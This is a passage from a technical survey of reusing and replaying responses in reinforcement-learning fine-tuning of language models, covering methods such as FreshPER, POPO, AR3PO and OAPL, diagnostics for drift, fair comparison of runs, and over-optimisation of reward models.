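$$p=\big(|r|+\epsilon\big)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau},$$

where r is the reward, ε is a small constant and τ is usually 500. The chance of replaying a response is proportional to p^0.6, so it halves about every 580 updates. After each update on fresh responses, the run makes two more on replayed ones.

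The table shows the best score each method reached during training on four of the seven main tasks. The undecayed version uses the same priority without the age factor.

| Task | No replay | Undecayed priority | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (simple version) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
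| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Without the decay, old responses with large rewards kept filling the batches, and replay hurt performance on all four tasks. The best τ varied by task. On Sokoban, the score fell from 2.30 with τ at 500 to −0.90 with τ at 1,500. On a text version of FrozenLake, a navigation game, a τ of 1,000 worked best. A τ of 500 scored 0.266, below the 0.297 reached without replay in the main comparison. Replay gave no benefit on an easy navigation task or on GSM8K, where the model already solved more than 93% of the problems.

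FreshPER's priority would need changing for RLHF. Adding 10 to every reward-model score leaves the model's preferences unchanged but makes all the priorities nearly equal. The size of the advantage is a safer basis for the priority because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

### Replacing groups without a signal

*RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents POPO, a method that removes groups in which every response earned the same reward and replaces them with the most recent stored groups that had mixed rewards. DAPO instead generates new responses to fill the gaps. The table gives average test accuracy, with training time in brackets.

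| Model and task | GRPO | DAPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Countdown | 51.6 (2.8 h) | 61.5 (5.6 h) | 60.4 (3.2 h) |
| 3B, geometry with images | 44.9 (6.8 h) | 50.6 (11.2 h) | 50.0 (6.8 h) |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 53.8 (16 h) | 55.1 (30 h) | 55.1 (16 h) |
| 7B, mathematics | 61.7 (31 h) | 63.2 (55 h) | 63.3 (34 h) |

POPO came close to DAPO's accuracy in roughly half the time. On Countdown it generated 205,000 responses, as GRPO did, while DAPO generated 877,000.

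The age and weighting of replayed groups both affected training. Drawing groups at random from a buffer ten times as large made training collapse. Choosing groups by their measured KL divergence gave similar accuracy to choosing the newest, but took 4.8 hours instead of 3.2. Training also collapsed when replayed groups were treated as though the current policy had generated them. Clipping the full ratio between the current and behaviour policies was stable but slowed learning. POPO instead uses decoupled PPO, which clips only the change since the current iteration began.

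POPO would have little to do in ordinary RLHF, where few groups lack a signal.

*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces AR3PO, which stores only correct responses. AR3PO generates responses to each prompt in stages and stops after the first stage that contains a correct one. If every response is wrong, it replaces one with a correct response to the same prompt from earlier in training. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, AR3PO averaged 43.1 on four benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for DAPO and 42.2 for GRPO.

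AR3PO generated 4.2 times fewer responses than DAPO but only 1.4 times fewer than GRPO. Most of that saving probably comes from stopping early, since the run reused a stored response for only about 10% of prompts, and only after prompts began to repeat. The way it used the stored response also affected the result:

| Use of the stored correct response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Train on it, with its original probabilities in the ratio | 41.8 |
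| Train on it, with probabilities recomputed under the current policy | 42.8 |
| Use its reward in the baseline but don't train on it | 43.1 |

Importance sampling requires the original probabilities, yet using them gave the lowest score. Extreme ratios may be one reason, and another is that the stored responses are not a representative sample of the old policy's outputs.

### The bias from replaying only successes

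An importance weight corrects for the policy that wrote a response but not for any later filtering of responses. Mao and colleagues raise this objection to methods that replay selected successes. If the old policy μ solved a problem with probability p, a draw from a buffer of its correct responses yields a given response y with probability μ(y)/p, not μ(y). The usual weight π(y)/μ(y) is then too large by a factor of 1/p, which is 4 for a problem solved a quarter of the time and 100 for one solved once in 100 attempts. The buffer also lacks the failures that should balance these successes.

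Replaying only correct responses also distorts a group's baseline. *RLEP* (2025) adds stored correct responses to each fresh group and computes advantages over the mixture. If two of eight fresh responses are correct and RLEP adds two stored correct ones, the group's success rate rises from 25% to 40%, which is not the success rate of any policy.

AR3PO's third option avoids most of this bias because every response it trains on is fresh. When a whole group has failed, the stored success lowers the advantages of the failures from zero to a negative number. Making failures less likely makes successes more likely by the same total, so on average the gradient still points towards a higher success rate. The only distortion is that hard prompts count for more. POPO's filter is also fairly harmless, since the groups it leaves out have zero advantages and would have added nothing to the gradient.

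A biased method can still improve a model. The method in *ExGRPO* (Zhan et al., 2026) favours correct responses when choosing what to replay, and the paper reports average gains over on-policy training of 3.5 points on mathematics and 7.6 on general benchmarks. But heavy reuse can have side effects that accuracy scores don't reveal. *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* (Liang et al., 2026) found that off-policy training favoured shorter responses and that very stale data made the model stop checking its own reasoning.

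Replaying the highest-scoring responses, the RLHF equivalent of replaying successes, also selects for the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error with the same distribution. If a response scores 2 points above the mean, on average 1 point comes from higher quality and 1 from error. Each replay trains the policy on that error again.

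### A loss designed for old responses

OAPL, from Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replaces importance weighting with a regression. It starts from the ideal policy for a reward with a KL penalty, here measured from the generator's policy μ instead of the usual reference policy. For that ideal policy, β log(π/μ) equals the reward minus a constant for each prompt. OAPL trains the policy to satisfy this equation by minimising

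$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-\big(r(y)-\hat V\big)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(y_i)/\beta},$$

where G is the number of responses in the group.

If one of four responses is correct, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1, then V̂ is 0.36, and the loss is lowest when the correct response is 1.90 times as likely as before and each wrong one is 0.70 times as likely. If an update overshoots these values, the loss moves the probabilities back toward them, whereas PPO's clipping only stops moving them further away. The loss also uses the log of the probability ratio, which for a long response is a sum over tokens instead of a product.

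On three mathematics competitions, OAPL outperformed GRPO, even though OAPL's generator received new weights only every 50 updates, while GRPO's responses were at most one update old. On coding problems with a lag of about 400 updates, OAPL matched DeepCoder, a published model trained with a version of GRPO, using about 200,000 responses instead of 650,000. The saving is slightly smaller than these counts suggest because DeepCoder's early responses had a shorter length limit. Ritter and colleagues also report the best of four checkpoints.

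OAPL empties its buffer whenever the generator gets new weights, because V̂ is valid only if all the responses in a group come from one policy. It can train on very old responses, but it does not mix responses from different policies. OAPL is a plausible candidate for RLHF because it has no importance ratio that can become very large and already includes a KL penalty, but these experiments did not test it on RLHF.

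### When the reward model changes

If an RLHF project retrains its reward model on new comparisons partway through training, the stored scores may not be comparable with new ones. For example, if the old reward model gave typical responses a score of 5 and the new one gives them 2, every stored response in a group that mixes old and new scores looks about 3 points better than an equally good fresh one. Training then pushes the policy back toward its older responses. Stored verifiable rewards don't have this problem, because the correct answer to a mathematics problem, for instance, doesn't change during training.

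Importance weights can't correct for a change of reward model, because they depend only on the policies' probabilities. The remedy is to rescore every stored response with the new reward model and then recompute the baselines, advantages and priorities. Rescoring takes one pass over each response, which is far less computation than generating a replacement. A critic also has to learn the new reward scale before its predictions are useful again. Rewards that came directly from users can't be recomputed, so if what users want changes, the safest course is to discard the old responses.

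## Checking whether reuse helps or harms a run

Training reward alone can't show whether reuse is working. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a common RLHF pattern in which training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. Reuse can cause other failures too, and telling them apart takes several measurements. These measurements are best logged from the start, because many depend on batches that the run soon discards.

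### What to log

Most of these measures take little compute and can be recorded at every update. The held-out score requires new responses and a judge, so computing it every ten or twenty batches is more realistic.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratio, mean and spread | Wrong log-probabilities if the mean is far from 1, dominant samples if the spread is wide | Token ratios can look normal while whole-response ratios vary widely |
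| Effective sample size | How evenly the batch contributes | Capping the weights first makes it look better |
| Clipped or masked fraction | How much of the batch the limits remove | A small fraction can contain the fastest-changing tokens |
| KL divergence to the behaviour policy | Drift since the responses were generated | Some software leaves out the inner updates |
| KL divergence to the reference policy | Drift over the whole run | Good and bad changes both increase it |
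| Gradient norm | Sudden instability | After gradient clipping, it can't exceed the limit |
| Entropy | Loss of variety in the responses | Some decline is normal as the policy learns |
| Response length | Padding, or answers that have become too short | Longer answers are sometimes better |
| Held-out score | Whether responses are improving | Judges have biases, and small test sets are noisy |

Effective sample size should be computed separately for each update in a batch. In *Sample-Efficient RLOO via Off-Policy Rollout Reuse*, a Stanford course project, Zhaoyang Li (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown with verifiable rewards. With two updates per batch, the effective sample size averaged 69% of the actual sample size. It was always 100% for the first update, so it must have been about 39% for the second.

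A run can also fail with a reasonable average. One run with two updates per batch and no importance weights averaged 58% but solved nothing by the end, while one of the best runs averaged 42%. The failed run never applied the weights, so their evenness had little effect on its gradient.

In the verl user guide, Li also suggests warnings when the mean weight leaves the range 0.5 to 2, the standard deviation of the weights exceeds 1, or the KL divergence exceeds 0.1. These limits aren't very consistent with each other. If the mean weight is 1, a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to an effective fraction of 50%, well above the 30% at which Li suggests a warning. The KL figure is an average per token, so 0.1 adds up to 30 nats over a 300-token response. A large change from the run's early batches is probably a better warning sign than a fixed limit.

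In verl's decoupled mode, these figures compare the generator with the policy at the start of the update phase, so they exclude any drift from the inner updates. In bypass mode, they compare the generator with the current policy and include that drift. To track drift from the inner updates, a decoupled run should also log the spread of PPO's own ratio.

The simplest estimate of the KL divergence to the behaviour policy is the average of −log r over the sampled tokens, where r is the importance ratio. This estimate can be negative by chance. For two tokens with ratios of 1.10 and 0.95, it is −0.022. Both verl and swift also record the average of r − 1 − log r, which has the same expected value but is never negative. For the same two tokens, it is 0.003.

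A spike in the gradient norm may come too late to be a useful warning. *Stable Asynchrony*, by Huang and colleagues, reports a run with capped weights that collapsed soon after a brief spike.

The held-out score should come from prompts outside the training set and a judge other than the training reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a system for simulating human feedback, compared models on 805 instructions. Most win rates had standard errors of nearly two percentage points, so a two-point change between checkpoints could easily be noise. Judges also tend to prefer longer responses. Huang and colleagues' summarisation replication checked for this by comparing summaries of similar length, and PPO still beat the supervised model.

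### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a PPO run for RLHF generates 512 responses per batch and makes four full passes over them. The table uses invented numbers.

| Measure | Batch 50 | Batch 100 | Batch 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Held-out win rate | 56% | 61% | 60% |
| Effective fraction, first update | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Effective fraction, fourth update | 80% | 55% | 25% |
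| Clipped tokens, fourth update | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| KL to behaviour policy, fourth update | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| KL to reference policy | 6 | 14 | 27 |
| Average length in tokens | 210 | 235 | 300 |

The reward model's score is still rising, but the win rate has stopped improving. At batch 150, the effective fraction (computed from whole-response ratios before any cap) is 95% on the first update, 82% on the second, 52% on the third and 25% on the fourth. A mismatch between generation and training software, or responses that had waited in a queue, would have lowered the first figure too, so most of the drift must come from the inner updates.

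Longer responses explain only a little of the decline. If the drift per token had stayed the same, the growth from 210 to 300 tokens would have lowered the fourth figure from 80% to about 73%. The drop to 25% means that the policy is moving much further on each batch than it did earlier. Three-quarters of the batch isn't necessarily wasted, though, because PPO weights each token separately.

The first change to make is reducing the number of passes from four to two while keeping the learning rate the same. This removes the two updates with the most drift. Halving the learning rate would also reduce drift, but it would weaken the updates on fresh responses too. A tighter cap on the weights would limit extreme samples without addressing why they became extreme.

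To test the change, one can restart from the checkpoint at batch 100 and continue it twice, once with four passes and once with two. One should compare the branches at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, because the branch with fewer updates will move more slowly. If the two-pass branch has a higher win rate at the same divergence, the extra passes were harmful. If both branches have the same win rate at each divergence, dropping two passes has only slowed the run, and the reward model is the more likely problem. One can then stop at the best checkpoint or retrain the reward model on new comparisons.

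### Comparing settings fairly

Whether reuse appears to help can depend on what is held equal between the runs being compared. Suppose a run makes one update on each of 100 batches and takes 100 hours, 85 of them spent on generation. The table shows how long a run with four passes per batch should be to match this run in each of four ways.

| Quantity held equal | Batches | Updates | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
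| Responses generated | 100 | 400 | 145 |
| Updates | 25 | 100 | 36 |
| Arithmetic | 31 | 123 | 45 |
| Hours | 69 | 276 | 100 |

The arithmetic row counts only the policy and assumes that training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it. Reuse looks less efficient by this measure than by hours, because generation takes most of the time but only a quarter of the arithmetic in the one-update run. Matching by responses makes sense when each response is costly to judge, for example because a person has to rate it. Hours matter most to someone renting a fixed number of GPUs.

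These measures differed in Zhaoyang Li's project. Over 40 updates, a run with four updates per batch needed a quarter as many responses as a run with one, but it took 47 minutes instead of 109, so it was only 2.3 times faster. Held-out accuracy was 42.2% over three seeds with reuse and 38.8% in a single run without it. The test set's noise was about three points, so this is better evidence that reuse did no harm than that it improved the model.

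The result of a comparison can depend as much on its length as on the measure used. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares two asynchronous systems on reasoning tasks. One makes several updates on each complete batch, and the other generates continuously while the trainer runs. Both approached a similar final pass rate, but the continuous system needed much less compute to get there. A short comparison would therefore clearly favor the continuous system, even though a long one would show little difference.

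Peak and final scores can also rank runs differently. When Zhaoyang Li trained the model for 100 updates without reuse, accuracy on a 50-problem test peaked at 52.5% after 40 to 60 updates and then fell to 8%. Entropy dropped from 0.42 to 0.05 over the run, while training reward stayed high. The main run with four updates per batch scored 48.6% after 40 updates, so the run without reuse had a higher peak score but a much lower final score. However, no run with four updates per batch was long enough to show whether it would have collapsed too.

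A fair report gives both scores. When many checkpoints have noisy scores, the highest score is partly luck, so it helps to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure it on another.

Several seeds are necessary because some failures don't happen in every run. In the summarisation replication, only two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimised the reward model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the starting policy. If half of all runs fail, the chance of missing the problem is one in two with one seed and one in eight with three.

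Each level of reuse also needs its own learning rate. For asynchronous training, Song and colleagues recommend searching coarsely over the learning rate and the interval between weight transfers, then testing at the full intended length. The same approach suits inner epochs. When doubling the number of passes, one should try at least the current learning rate and half of it, and try as many rates for the run without reuse. Zhaoyang Li used the same rate throughout, so the lower accuracy with 16 updates per batch may be partly due to a rate that was too high.

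### More updates against an imperfect reward model

Even with a perfectly corrected gradient, a run can over-optimise an imperfect reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then used PPO to optimise a policy against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

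With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score's gain followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The gain is largest at d* = exp(α/β − 1). At k times that distance, the formula gives k(1 − log k) times the largest gain, or 61% of it when k is 2.

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If each reused update moved the policy as far as a fresh one, a run that would peak after 200 batches with one update per batch would peak after 50 with four updates per batch. By batch 100, it would have lost 39% of its best gain. This is an extrapolation, because they used mostly default PPO settings and did not vary reuse.

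"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports experiments in which a KL penalty worked like early stopping. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't raise the score at a given divergence, though this result may depend on the settings. The paper also calculates, but does not test, the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons. If α and β stayed the same, retraining once, halfway to the old peak, would increase the gain at the old peak's distance by 69%.

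AlpacaFarm's PPO runs used two inner epochs and lasted 390 batches of 512 responses, but performance typically peaked very early. The best model trained on simulated preferences came from batch 40. The win rate also eventually fell with real human preferences, while the reward model's score was still rising.

The decline disappeared when the preferences came from a single, very consistent GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues suggest that disagreement and inconsistency among human labellers make the reward model worse and so easier to exploit. Testing reuse with cleaner labels than the real project will have could therefore make four passes look safe when they are not.

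*UMM-RM* (2025) made four updates for every 256 responses, using prompts from AlpacaFarm. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score again rose early and then collapsed. A reward model built by training several expert subnetworks and merging them largely prevented the collapse. The PPO settings stayed the same, so the difference came from the quality of the reward model, and four updates per batch did not cause the collapse by themselves.

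None of these experiments isolates reuse as the cause of over-optimisation. Noukhovitch and colleagues came closer by testing extra updates per minibatch, which increased drift, but those runs increased both data reuse and the amount of optimisation. A cleaner test would keep the reward model, the learning rate and the total number of updates fixed, vary only the number of passes, and compare gold scores at equal KL divergence.

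### Drift as a budget

A run can stop reusing a batch when drift reaches a set limit, rather than after a fixed number of passes. Zhaoyang Li's results give some support for this, because drift predicted failure much better than the number of updates did. The project measured drift as half the average squared log ratio between the current and behaviour policies. Every run that reused responses without a correction had an average drift above 4,000 and finished with an accuracy of zero, even with only two updates per batch. A run with 16 updates per batch and capped importance weights had a drift of about 383 and scored 34.9%.

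Drift from the behaviour policy was much worse at ranking the runs that worked. PPO with two updates per batch had a drift of 0.9 and scored 27.6%, while PPO with eight had a drift of 13.7 and scored 42.1%. The long run without reuse collapsed even though its drift was zero. Very large drift seems to be a sign of failure, but small drift doesn't guarantee success. This reading fits the results and is simpler than the single law connecting drift and accuracy that Zhaoyang Li describes.

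The project also tested a controller that discarded each batch once the effective fraction fell below a limit. With limits of 50%, 70% and 90%, the controller always stopped after two updates, because the fraction dropped from 100% to about 37% after a single update. Training with the controller scored 41.1% on the held-out problems, about the same as training with four updates per batch. A lower learning rate might have made the drift gradual enough for different limits to stop at different points.

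Zhaoyang Li attributes the benefit of moderate reuse to less noisy gradients because successive gradients pointed in more similar directions. This is weak evidence, since successive gradients from one batch share the same sampling noise and can agree without being more accurate. Song and colleagues add that low agreement doesn't prove that a run is stable.

RLHF also needs a limit on the distance from the reference policy, and the right limit depends on how much preference data trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

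$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Raising K much beyond log M brings little further gain and risks over-optimisation. If everything else stays the same, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds only 2.3 to log M and increases the gain by about 11%. More preference data therefore justifies a larger limit, but only slightly.

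Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, but they used methods that select or reweight the reference policy's responses, not PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO reaches a much larger KL divergence than choosing the best of several responses for a similar gain. The slow growth with data may carry over to PPO, but log M can't be used directly as the limit for a PPO run.

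A KL penalty can help keep a run within such a limit, but its form matters when responses are old. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares four forms on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an asynchrony setting of 10. Training was stable when the plain log ratio between the current and reference policies was in the reward, and when a never-negative estimate of the KL divergence was in the loss. Swapping the two estimates made training less stable, as did having no penalty. Part of the reason may be that the gradient of the plain log ratio averages to zero on fresh responses, so putting it directly in the loss does little to keep the policy close to the reference. PPO-based RLHF usually puts the plain log ratio in the reward, one of the two stable forms.
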